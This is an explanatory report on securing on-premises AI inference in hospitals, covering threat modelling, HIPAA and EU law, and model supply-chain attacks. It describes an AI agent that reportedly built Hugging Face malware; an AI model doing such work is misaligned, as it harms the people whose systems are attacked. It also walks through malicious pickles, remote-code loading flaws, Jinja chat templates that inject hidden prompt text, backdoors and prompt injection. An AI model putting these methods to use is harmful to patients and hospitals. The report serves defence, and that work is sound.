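# Threat models for on-premises AI inference in health care

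## What is on-premises AI inference, and what must a hospital protect?

Inference means running a trained AI model on new input to get an answer. When a doctor types a question into a commercial chatbot, the question travels to the provider's data centre, where inference takes place. With on-premises inference, the model runs on hardware the hospital controls, and no outside AI provider handles the request. Hospitals choose this mostly for privacy. Clinical text is full of protected health information (PHI), health data that someone could link to an identifiable patient, and laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union restrict who else may handle it.

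A hospital that keeps its data on site is responsible for defending the system that processes it. It can plan that defense with a threat model, which is a structured account of what to protect, from whom, along which attack paths, and with which controls.

Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text. To run one, a hospital needs its weights, the numbers learned in training. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because the developers typically withhold the details of training. The hospital therefore has little evidence of how the weights were produced. It usually downloads them from a model registry, which may be public (Hugging Face is the best known) or internal.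 The model also needs loading code, software packages, container images (bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run) and, later, updates. Together these make up the model supply chain, everything external that a deployed model depends on.

### The path of one request

Suppose a radiologist has finished a CT report and wants a version the patient can read. She opens a web page on a ward workstation (in security, a user's device is called an endpoint), pastes in the report and asks for plain wording. Her request passes through much the same parts from one hospital to the next. The parts below match the system at University Hospital Bonn, which Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) describe in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*.

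The text crosses the hospital network encrypted with TLS, which browsers also use for secure pages. It arrives at a reverse proxy, a program that takes connections from users and forwards only the permitted ones. The proxy has to decrypt the request to do this. It is needed because the software behind it controls access poorly on its own. vLLM, a common program for serving models, can require a secret key at its API, the network address that accepts model requests. But vLLM's *Security* guide lists other addresses on the same server that respond without a key, and recommends a proxy with an allowlist, an explicit list of what it may forward.

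The chat application comes next. It manages accounts and displays the conversation, and it is the first place the report is stored. According to Open WebUI's *History & Search* page, Open WebUI automatically saves every chat to an internal database, and users can still search and download chats they have archived. A community tutorial, Open WebUI's *Open-WebUI Internal SQLite Database*, states that the same database holds hashed (scrambled) passwords and users' API keys, and that uploaded files are kept in a folder beside it. Anyone who copies the directory containing the database and that folder gets both patient text and credentials.

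The chat application sends the report and the instruction as one prompt to the inference server, which consists of a machine and serving software, such as vLLM or Ollama, that load the weights and answer requests. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the answer on a graphics processor (GPU) whose memory holds the weights. To avoid repeating work, it keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed in a KV cache. Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of privacy in health-care LLMs, that prompts are plain text at this stage, even if TLS protected them in transit, and that a snapshot of GPU memory or of the cache could expose a whole patient dialogue. Such data normally lasts only until the server reuses the memory. Where several machines share one model, the traffic between them is also exposed,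 since vLLM does not encrypt it by default and relies on an isolated network.

The server may also write the request, including the report, to a log. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists request logging as off by default, but an administrator can turn it on. The chat application then stores the answer with the question and sends it through the proxy to the browser. The radiologist checks the answer and copies it into a letter or the patient's record. If the hospital backs up the chat database, as it should, the backup contains another copy.

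### From a laptop to a central server

Not every set-up has all these parts. The hardware a model needs depends largely on its number of weights, or parameter count, and compression reduces that need. Nahm and colleagues estimate that storing each weight in four bits shrinks a 140 GB model to about 35 GB, and that a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters stored this way takes about 5 GB and runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let users set this up in a few clicks. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* describes a tool for emergency department reports whose developers chose models under 10 GB so that they would run through Ollama on a laptop, because a link to a computing cluster may be impractical in an emergency department. On a laptop, the path described above is contained in a single device. There may be no proxy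 or separate login, and anyone who steals the laptop also gets everything stored on it.

A hospital can also buy an appliance, a machine or sealed software package that a supplier installs on site and often maintains. Little has been published about these appliances. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) describes the closest example, a supplier's component inside the electronic record environment of a Brazilian teaching hospital. The hospital and its record-system supplier jointly approved the component, which sends no data outside the hospital's perimeter. It structures records for other software to query, so it is not strictly a model appliance, but it does put an outside company's code in the same environment as the records.

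The central server is the arrangement with the best evidence of everyday use. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* mentions Japanese hospitals that run LLMs on internal servers to help with documentation. University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany, which has published figures, opened its service on 3 March 2025, running Llama 3.2-Vision, Meta's 90-billion-parameter open-weight model, on a server with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of users two months later. Of 1,484 staff in the target groups, 322 had registered, and 91 of those returned complete answers: 40 from administration, 27 from health care and 24 from research.

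About three in five respondents used the service at least weekly, and 40 of the 91 said it saved them at least half an hour a week. These figures are self-reported, and Grünig and colleagues expect that early adopters were more likely to respond. The range of tasks is more useful for a threat model than the satisfaction scores. Just over half of the administrators used the service to draft correspondence, compared with 6 of the 27 health care staff. Half of the researchers used it to revise scientific papers, and decision support was mainly a clinical use. A chat database behind such a service could plausibly hold personnel letters, unpublished research and patient notes together.

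Twelve respondents complained of false answers, such as invented references, which the service produced with no attacker involved. Seven users wanted to supply files such as PDFs, and others wanted a link to the hospital information system. The Magdeburg team also intended researchers to send large amounts of patient data straight to the API, bypassing the chat window. A threat model has to cover each of these connections. The team put the running cost at about €150 per million tokens, roughly ten times the price of a public cloud service. That figure excludes hardware maintenance, upgrades and security patches.

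### What is at stake, and who might attack it

Security engineers usually group what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality covers PHI wherever it is stored, as well as credentials stored nearby, since a stolen password or key may open systems that hold far more data than the chat history. Integrity means that answers are correct. A simplified report that omits the word "no" before "sign of malignancy" does harm whether the cause is a hacker or a bad model. Loss of availability is an inconvenience at first, but it becomes a clinical problem once a department relies on the service.

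Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, turn the same three concerns into attackers' goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and cutting off access. For each goal they draw an attack tree, a diagram with the goal at the top and the steps towards it branching below. Some steps are alternatives, and others are needed together. They then score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the two. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness gets 4 × 5 = 20, and one patient's data appearing in another patient's session gets 3 × 3 = 9. The scores are the researchers' own judgement, which outside experts have not yet reviewed, and the detailed scores cover only the first goal, so they are more useful for deciding which risks to discuss first than for reaching final conclusions.

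The most obvious attackers are criminal groups, especially those that use ransomware, which is software that encrypts an organisation's files until it pays. A typical intrusion might begin with remote code execution, in which the attacker runs commands of their choice on a machine over a network. The attacker then moves from that machine to others on the same network, which is called lateral movement, and moves data out without permission, which is called exfiltration. Hospitals defend against this with segmentation, which divides the network into zones and controls the traffic between them, and default-deny egress, which blocks all outgoing connections except those on an allowlist. The Bonn system relies heavily on both.

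An attacker who publishes an altered model or a malicious software package can skip those early stages and wait for the hospital to download it.

Insiders already have access to the system. The most powerful is the privileged administrator, a person or account that can change the system, read its memory or logs, or grant access to others. Tahera and colleagues regard internal adversaries as the most persistent risk during inference because their activity looks like ordinary work and rarely sets off an alarm. They include staff who mean no harm but still leak patient data, such as a clinician who pastes a full record into a test prompt or an engineer who leaves patient text in a debugging trace.

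RSNA's *Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology* summarises a report led by Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli. The report separates weaknesses inherent to AI, such as corrupted training data, from weaknesses in the surrounding system, which could let an attacker read patient data or install software. A hospital that runs the model in-house is responsible for nearly all of that surrounding system.

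### Drawing the system and asking six questions

Threat models often start with a data-flow diagram. The analyst draws the people and outside systems that the organisation does not control (entities), the running programs (processes), the places where data is stored (data stores) and the arrows between them (data flows). The analyst also draws trust boundaries, which are lines where incoming data or commands should be checked before they are trusted. The analyst then checks the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials form its name.

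| Threat | Meaning | Example in the radiologist's request |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or system | Someone logs in with her stolen password |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone swaps the weights file for an altered one |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An administrator reads her chats and deletes the log entry |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | A copy of the chat database leaves the hospital |
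| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A flood of long prompts ties up the GPU |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond those granted | An ordinary account gains control of the model's settings |

The categories apply to AI fairly easily. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review, treats tampering as including manipulation of training data, the model's inputs and outputs, and the configuration files and access permissions around it.

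*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) applies this method to a similar case, in which a health-care organisation imports a finished model and runs it on its own infrastructure without fine-tuning (further training on the organisation's data). The paper's diagram has 5 entities, 33 data flows, 7 processes and 4 data stores. The entities are the user, a translation service, a medical knowledge base, a set of outside analysis tools and the third-party repository that supplies the model. The data stores hold patient records, intermediate working data, model versions, and metrics and logs.

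The STRIDE threats to consider depend on the kind of element. Entities are subject to spoofing and repudiation; data flows to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; data stores to those three plus repudiation; and processes to all six. Applying these categories to every element gives 167 combinations to consider, before the analyst removes flows that stay inside one boundary. The paper includes worked examples for one element of each kind. Nagaraja and Bahsi class the LLM as a process because an attacker could impersonate the component that feeds it prompts, and because loose access controls could give it more rights than it should have. If the LLM were classed as a data store, the analysis would leave out both spoofing and elevation of privilege.

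The analysis uses eight trust boundaries and generally excludes interactions between components inside the same one. This keeps the work manageable, but it also treats the store of model versions and the process that deploys them as mutually trusted. The diagram therefore shows no further check on a bad model that gets past their shared boundary.

One way a hospital could end up with a bad model is poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data or weights. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude poisoning of the training data and tampering inside the supplier's repository because they assume that service-level agreements with the model's provider cover both. But they also say that the model may come from an open-source provider, and it is hard to see what agreement a hospital would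 then have. Mistral Large 3, for example, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, under which the work comes "as is" and without warranties. A hospital might buy a support contract from a company that packages such a model, but it would have to check closely whether the contract covers the training data. If the hospital simply downloads the model, the assumption leaves these threats out of the analysis without making anyone responsible for them.

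Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2026 attack trees close only part of this gap. They now include fine-tuning and model poisoning, but the poisoning branch requires an active schedule of retraining or fine-tuning. A hospital that never retrains its model therefore appears safe from poisoning, even if someone poisoned the model before the hospital downloaded it.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) arranges threats by when they occur, unlike the earlier diagram, which arranges them by component. Poisoning happens before the model enters clinical use. After deployment, attacks come through the input, mainly as prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it should only process. The paper's checklist assigns each safeguard to an owner. Developers document where the model came from and what they changed.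 The hospital's IT security team checks the training data documentation and independently tests the model for backdoors, and a clinical governance committee judges the model's medical performance. Once the model is in use, the safeguards are login and rate limits, input screening, output controls, and a clinician's approval before any high-impact action, such as changing a record.

This assigns the duty to someone, which is an advance, but it is less clear whether the hospital can carry it out. Developers of open-weight models typically withhold the training details that the IT team is supposed to verify, so a hospital that followed the checklist strictly would have to reject many of the models it could run or rely on the backdoor tests alone. Goh and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and in need of validation in real hospitals. Their checklist also omits patching the inference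 server and restricting its network connections.

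## Which risks leave and which arrive when the model moves in-house?

With a cloud service, the provider is responsible for patching the inference server and restricting its network connections. A hospital that moves the model in-house takes over these jobs and several others, but it stops sending patient text to another company.

Almost any on-premises system compares well with a consumer chatbot into which staff paste patient records, but a cloud service under a contract that covers PHI is a harder comparison. HIPAA calls this contract a business associate agreement and the outside company that handles PHI for the hospital a business associate. The *cloud computing* guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, allows a hospital to process PHI in the cloud once it has signed such an agreement, provided it follows the other HIPAA rules. The cloud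 provider is then liable to both the regulator and the hospital if it fails to safeguard the data. Skipping the agreement is itself a violation, and HHS settled with one organisation that had put the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without one.

Contracts vary, so the cloud column below describes a typical division of work.

| Duty | Contracted cloud service | On-premises server |
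|---|---|---|
| Who can see the plaintext? | Hospital users and, potentially, the provider's administrators | Hospital users and, potentially, the hospital's administrators and maintenance vendors |
| Who holds the keys? | The provider, the hospital or both, depending on the contract | The hospital |
| Who patches? | The provider patches the servers; the hospital patches its own devices | The hospital patches everything |
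| Who watches for attacks? | The provider watches its platform; the hospital watches its accounts and devices | The hospital, at all hours |
| Who absorbs an overload? | The provider, up to the limits in the contract | The hospital, with the GPUs it has bought |
| Who decides how long to keep prompts? | Both, through the contract | The hospital, within the law |
| Who answers for a breach? | The provider must tell the hospital, which must tell patients; either may be liable | The hospital, and any vendor that handles PHI for it |

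### Data can stay in the building and still be readable

Encryption protects data less during inference than in storage. A hospital can encrypt a backup, keep the key and leave the file with a provider that cannot read it. HHS calls this a no-view service but still treats the provider as a business associate. But an ordinary inference server must hold the prompt in memory as plain text, whoever owns the machine. Some methods compute directly on encrypted data, but they are so slow that Dhiman (2026), in *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings*, would reserve them for narrow, highly sensitive calculations.

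Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026), in *DICOMPUTE*, distinguish several properties that people tend to lump together as privacy. Data residency means requests and logs stay within a chosen jurisdiction. Administrative sovereignty means the institution controls the operator, the keys, the access policy and the audit trail. Transport confidentiality prevents anyone on the network from reading messages in transit. Execution confidentiality prevents the people who run the machine from reading them while the model processes them. The paper also includes protection of outputs and of metadata such as prompt length and timing.

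An on-premises server gives a hospital data residency and sovereignty, and TLS adds transport confidentiality, but none of these hides a prompt from the server's administrator. Kakkad and colleagues therefore list insider access and host compromise as the risks that remain on-premises. A cloud service could offer better execution confidentiality if it used confidential computing (hardware that keeps memory encrypted against the machine's own operator) and the hospital's server did not.

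The researchers work for XDC Network, whose DICOMPUTE project would spread inference across many operators' machines, and they present hypotheses without measurements. Their point here is a distinction between concepts, so it doesn't need a benchmark the way a claim about speed or cost would.

Their residency rule has no exceptions. Any machine that receives a request must belong to a domain the hospital has approved for that request, whether the system is operating normally, retrying, collecting logs, monitoring or running an emergency fallback. Patient text can still leave a hospital that runs its model on-premises, for example if the server passes its overflow to a cloud model on busy mornings, or if monitoring software attaches a failed prompt to an error report and sends it to the software's maker. When no approved machine is free, the system should queue the request, use a fallback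 the hospital has already approved, or refuse.

### One attacker leaves and three stay

Dhiman's threat model for clinical AI has four kinds of adversary: external attackers, insiders, curious cloud or platform operators who read data on machines the hospital does not control, and inference adversaries who only query the model and try to work out from its answers what was in its training data.

Moving the model in-house removes the cloud operator as a threat. External attackers remain, but they now face the hospital's defences instead of the provider's. Insiders also remain, and the hospital's own administrators gain access that the provider's staff used to have. The inference adversary is less of a worry if the hospital runs a downloaded model unchanged, because the weights contain nothing learned from its patients. That changes if the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records.

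Dhiman then describes five reusable deployment patterns and the risk that remains with each. None consists simply of keeping the server on site. Three are for research and development. A de-identified analytics zone strips identifiers before analysts see the data, although free text can still identify a patient. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model and exchange only updates to its weights, but an attacker may be able to reconstruct some data from those updates. A synthetic data sandbox gives developers artificial records, which may resemble real ones too closely.

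The other two patterns apply to live use with identifiable patients. A confidential inference enclave runs the model in protected hardware when the hospital does not fully control the host. A hospital with its own server does not need one if it trusts its administrators. The PHI-minimising clinical assistant is relevant wherever the model runs. It puts a layer between the record system and the model that passes on only the records a request needs, removes identifiers where the task allows, and checks the output for any it missed. A radiologist who wants a plain-language CT report has to include the findings in the prompt, but can leave out the patient's name and date of birth.

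This pattern also deals with copies of patient data that hospitals tend to overlook. Many assistants use retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in the records and adds them to the prompt. The software searches using embeddings, which are numerical representations of the passages, kept in a vector store. An attacker can sometimes recover text from embeddings, so Dhiman treats the vector store as PHI, and does the same with prompt logs and the data sets used to test the model. Incident plans often leave all of these out. The business associate agreement has to cover them explicitly in the cloud, along with any training on the data, while on-premises the hospital has to find and protect each one itself.

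Dhiman offers the patterns as an engineering framework that cannot replace a legal review or a formal risk analysis. They still give reason to doubt that a model's location alone determines the risk, because most of the protection comes from sending the model less data.

### What the hospital gains and what it gives up

The strongest reason to move the model in-house is that the organization no longer routinely discloses PHI to a provider. Cloud providers also use subcontractors, and HHS counts each one that handles PHI as another business associate, so a single contract can expose a prompt to several companies. With an on-premises server, most of those companies no longer handle the data.

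The hospital also gains control over retention. A business associate agreement must require the provider to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends, but only where that is feasible. HIPAA does not give the hospital an automatic right to audit the provider or see its security documents, though the hospital can negotiate for these, and a large hospital group may well get them. A hospital that owns the server can inspect the disk directly. It can also decide when the model changes. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* counts this as an advantage of on-premises systems where a hospital has to validate each version before clinical use.

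The main argument for staying in the cloud is staffing. A large provider employs security staff around the clock and can patch one platform for all its customers at once, whereas a hospital may have a few engineers who also look after everything else. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* favours the cloud where an institution cannot run a service day and night. This is a sensible judgement, but the review gives no figures for breaches or patching times to support it. A provider's security work also does not protect against a stolen hospital password, and HHS does not hold providers responsible for failures that are entirely the customer's.

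Small hospitals are the hardest case, because the shortages of infrastructure, staff and funding that hold back their use of AI also make it hard to secure a server. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, cite these barriers as a reason to run models locally. They point out that a cloud contract takes legal review, an IT team and a budget for every query, and that rural and independent hospitals adopt AI at lower rates. But much of the cost of securing a local server is fixed, since someone has to read the logs whether the model answers a hundred requests a day or ten thousand. Kakkad and colleagues accept that on-demand cloud inference may be the better choice at low volume.

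Local hardware can also mean a weaker model. Alkiek and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Answering directly, it got 78.8% right and took about 10 seconds per question. Letting it reason first raised the score to 86.2% but took 81 seconds per question, too long for a clinician between patients. Those times are for a data-centre GPU, and a laptop would probably be slower. A hospital with its own GPU server may be able to run a larger model. Speed and accuracy also affect security, because staff who find the approved tool slow or poor may go back to a consumer chatbot that the hospital has no contract for and does not control.

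### HIPAA duties after the move

HIPAA's Security Rule covers all the electronic PHI that a hospital creates, receives, maintains or transmits, including PHI that it processes locally. The hospital must analyse the risks to that data and implement administrative, physical and technical safeguards. Dhiman advises repeating the analysis whenever a model or a data flow changes, and moving a model in-house changes both.

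A cloud provider must report to the hospital the security incidents it becomes aware of, including unsuccessful attempts, in as much detail as the contract specifies. A hospital that moves the model in-house loses these reports. If it doesn't detect an intrusion itself, it may not find out until the data turns up elsewhere.

If someone steals data encrypted at rest to HHS's standard but does not get the key, the theft is not a breach of unsecured PHI and does not trigger the duty to notify. Theft of a readable chat database normally would. The hospital may also still have business associates, because a supplier whose maintenance work involves handling PHI is one and needs an agreement, just as a cloud provider does.

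HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025 but had not finalised it as of December 2026. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* reports that the federal regulatory agenda now classes it as a "long-term action", after an earlier target of May 2026. Hospitals therefore remain under the existing rule, which last changed in 2013. That rule marks some measures as "addressable", so a hospital may adopt an alternative if it documents a good reason. The proposal would make those measures mandatory.

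HHS's proposal would require multi-factor authentication, in which users prove their identity in at least two ways, and wider use of encryption. Hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their equipment and a map of their network, scan for vulnerabilities every six months, and commission a penetration test (a simulated attack) every year. They would also have to segment their networks and write procedures for restoring critical systems and data within 72 hours of losing them. A hospital with an on-premises inference server would do all this itself, while one using a cloud service would obtain written verification from the provider at least once a year that certain technical safeguards were in place.

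*HIPAA Security Rule*, an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, cites HHS's estimate that complying with the proposed rule would cost $9 billion in the first year, and notes that organisations would have 240 days to comply. If HHS publishes the rule in July 2027 and keeps that period, the deadline will fall around March 2028. A hospital that buys a server now will probably still be using it then, so it makes sense to plan for the proposed measures even though HHS may soften them.

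HHS has not finalised this proposal, which is separate from the HIPAA rule it finalised on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) explains that the new rule amends the Privacy Rule, mainly on patients' access to their records, and leaves the Security Rule unchanged. The new rule also requires changes to business associate agreements by 18 January 2028 at the latest. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* speculates that hospitals might be able to amend each agreement once to cover both the new rule and the proposal.

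### Europe: a deployer, and perhaps a provider

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as a hospital does when it subscribes to a vendor's product.

Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that runs an open-weight model in-house, connects it to a chat application and offers the result to staff as its own service may be the system's provider as well as its deployer, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. The difference matters most for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Deployers of these must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Providers need a quality management system,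 technical documentation, automatic logging and a plan for monitoring the system in use, which would be a heavy burden for a hospital IT department.

Much of a hospital's AI use will not be high-risk under the Act. The high-risk class includes AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body and the uses listed in Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients. Drafting letters would not normally qualify, but a tool first used for that might qualify if it now suggests diagnoses, so the hospital has to keep track of what staff use it for.

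The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. High-risk systems in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public hospital would need to check whether it counts as a public authority.

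Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, systems have also had to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. A hospital that built its own service should check whether the marking duty applies to it.

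NIS2, the European Union's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, applies more directly to the server. It treats health care as a highly critical sector and generally covers providers with 50 or more staff. These providers must manage risk with measures including incident handling, backups, access control, multi-factor authentication where appropriate, and supply chain security. After a significant incident, a hospital must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Its management must approve the security measures and can be held liable for failures.

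These duties apply wherever the model runs, but a cloud provider is usually subject to NIS2 as well and has to report its own incidents. With an on-premises server, reporting within 24 hours depends on the hospital's ability to notice an attack itself. The details differ between countries because each must write the directive into national law. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that Ireland had not yet done so, and that EU legislators were already considering amendments.

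NIS2's supply-chain duty requires a hospital to consider the security practices of its direct suppliers. Open-weight models from a public registry may come with no supplier to question, so the hospital has to examine the model files themselves.

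## Can a downloaded model run hostile code?

A downloaded model can run hostile code because it is usually a repository, a folder that may hold programs alongside the weights. Loading it on the inference server may run a stranger's code before anyone sends the model a prompt. That code gets the same access as the serving software, which includes every prompt and perhaps passwords for other systems.

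### How a program gets into a model

The oldest way for a downloaded model to run hostile code is through pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which run when the file is loaded and can include calls to functions that have nothing to do with a model. For years developers used pickle to distribute weights for PyTorch, the library behind most open-weight models. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the pseudonymous researcher halaali198 (2026) described a repository that posed as one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It held no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker send commands to the victim's machine from one the attacker controls. The repository had 108 downloads in three days.

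A repository can also contain Python files. Loading libraries include code for common model designs, but a developer with a new design has to supply it. The `auto_map` entry in the repository's configuration names the Python file to use, and the loading software should run that file only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. The option's name is slightly misleading because the downloaded code runs on the user's own machine. Some legitimate models need the option, so users may be tempted to leave it on.

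Install scripts are a third way for hostile code to run. The user may start one by following the instructions on the model's page, or it may run automatically. npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, lets packages include scripts that run during installation. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* describes a package whose hidden script fetched malware from a public Hugging Face repository. Web-based chat applications often depend on npm packages, so a hospital can be exposed this way even if its model is harmless.

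The least obvious program is the chat template inside a GGUF file, the format that Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp run. This short program, written in the templating language Jinja, turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* attributes the format's popularity partly to the fact that each file contains everything needed for inference. When a radiologist asks for a plain-language report, the serving software may pass her request through a program that an unknown uploader wrote.

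The damage a template can do depends partly on the software that runs it. Cyber Security News reports that SGLang, an inference server comparable to vLLM, ran templates in a standard Jinja engine instead of a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. A hostile template could therefore run code on the server when someone used its reranking function, which sorts search results by relevance. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that this kind of attack fails in programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, because their template engine doesn't run on Python.

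But a template can do harm without running code outside its engine, by adding text to the conversation that never appears in the chat window. The AI security company Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated such templates in July 2025. It also found that an attacker could make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloadable file contained a different one. When the company reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio, their replies left users responsible for vetting models.

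### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors is a newer format for weights that stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a file runs no code. Its loader also rejects a file unless the declared tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights, fill it exactly. As Düzgün points out, this stops anyone from appending a program to the file, which GGUF allows.

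A hospital that accepts only safetensors weights has dealt with code in the weights file, but it still needs a rule for every other file in the folder. The chat template is in a separate file, which an attacker can alter just as easily. The configuration can still name Python files through `auto_map`, and the model's page can still include instructions to run a script.

### Three times vLLM let the code through

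In 2026, three published flaws in vLLM let a malicious repository run code on the server even with `trust_remote_code` off. Each has a CVE number, a public identifier for a software flaw.

The most direct case is CVE-2026-22807. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0, vLLM loaded the Python files named in `auto_map` without checking the setting. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, the code ran during server startup, so the attacker needed no access to the API. The attacker did need some influence over the repository or local folder that vLLM loaded. Copying a model to an internal drive first would not have helped if the copy included the hostile files.

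Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a narrower fault. vLLM's own code for two model types, NemotronVL and KimiK25, hard-coded the setting to "true", even when an administrator had explicitly set it to "false". Red Hat advises customers to load only trusted models and to restrict the server's access to untrusted repositories.

CVE-2026-41523 involved a different check, which vLLM's developers had written as an assert statement. Programmers mostly use assert statements to catch their own mistakes during development, and Python skips them in optimised mode. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious model could execute code in this mode on any vLLM version before 0.22.0. Servers running Python normally were not exposed.

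All three flaws require someone to load a malicious model, so an outsider cannot use them to break into a server that runs only vetted models. The first two worked even with remote code switched off, so the common practice of auditing a server's settings would not have revealed them. Switching remote code off is still worthwhile, but the hospital also has to know which version of vLLM it runs and whether the files it loads contain any Python.

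### The fake Privacy Filter

Other attackers persuade people to run the program. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal information in free text (The Hacker News, 2026). A hospital would have good reason to try it for removing names from reports before passing them to researchers or another model.

On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation of an OpenAI repository near the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), describes what happened to anyone who used it. The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an added instruction to run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

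The loader first produced fake training output to look like ordinary model code. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums. The function instead switched off the check that secure websites are genuine, fetched a command from a public text-sharing service and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could change what the loader did without editing the repository.

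That command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft Defender to ignore the next file. The script started that file through a scheduled task whose name resembled that of the Edge browser's updater, then deleted the task. The final program was an infostealer, malware that collects credentials and sends them to the attacker. It took saved passwords and session cookies from browsers, searched for SSH, VPN and file-transfer credentials, and captured every screen.

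The stolen cookies may be the worst loss for a hospital, because they let an attacker continue a session after the user has logged in and completed any multi-factor step. A screenshot taken while a patient's record is open is also PHI. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it.

On Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed without any message. The attack would therefore have affected the Windows laptop where a data analyst first tried the tool, but not a Linux inference server, so controls that cover only the server would have missed it.

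The repository reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Some press coverage omitted this caveat. Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, for example, refers to more than 240,000 computers. The number of real infections is unknown.

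HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same loader, uploaded two weeks earlier under names that borrowed from Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models. Popularity is evidently easy to fake. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in a separate campaign in late November 2026, which offered fake game cheats, the attackers' accounts gave each other some 340,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Attackers can also fake a model's download count, so a hospital can't rely on that count when choosing a model.

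### Malicious models from an AI agent

Unlike the Privacy Filter attack, which targeted desktop users, the models that the security company JFrog reported on 24 November 2026 targeted inference servers. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. The first model was disguised as a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and contained an `auto_map` entry that led to hostile Python files, two malicious pickles, and a chat template that tried to break out of the template engine. PyTorch has blocked such pickles by default since version 2.6, and the widely used transformers library runs templates in a sandbox. Neither protection helped users who had switched on `trust_remote_code`, because the Python files ran before the software read any weights.

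The code collected the passwords and keys available to the serving software, along with the token that a container uses to identify itself to Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. It uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face through the interface that developers use to publish models. The npm package in VPNCentral's report also stored stolen files on Hugging Face. A hospital that allows its server to reach Hugging Face for downloads may therefore also have given attackers a way to send out stolen data, unless its proxy separately blocks uploads.

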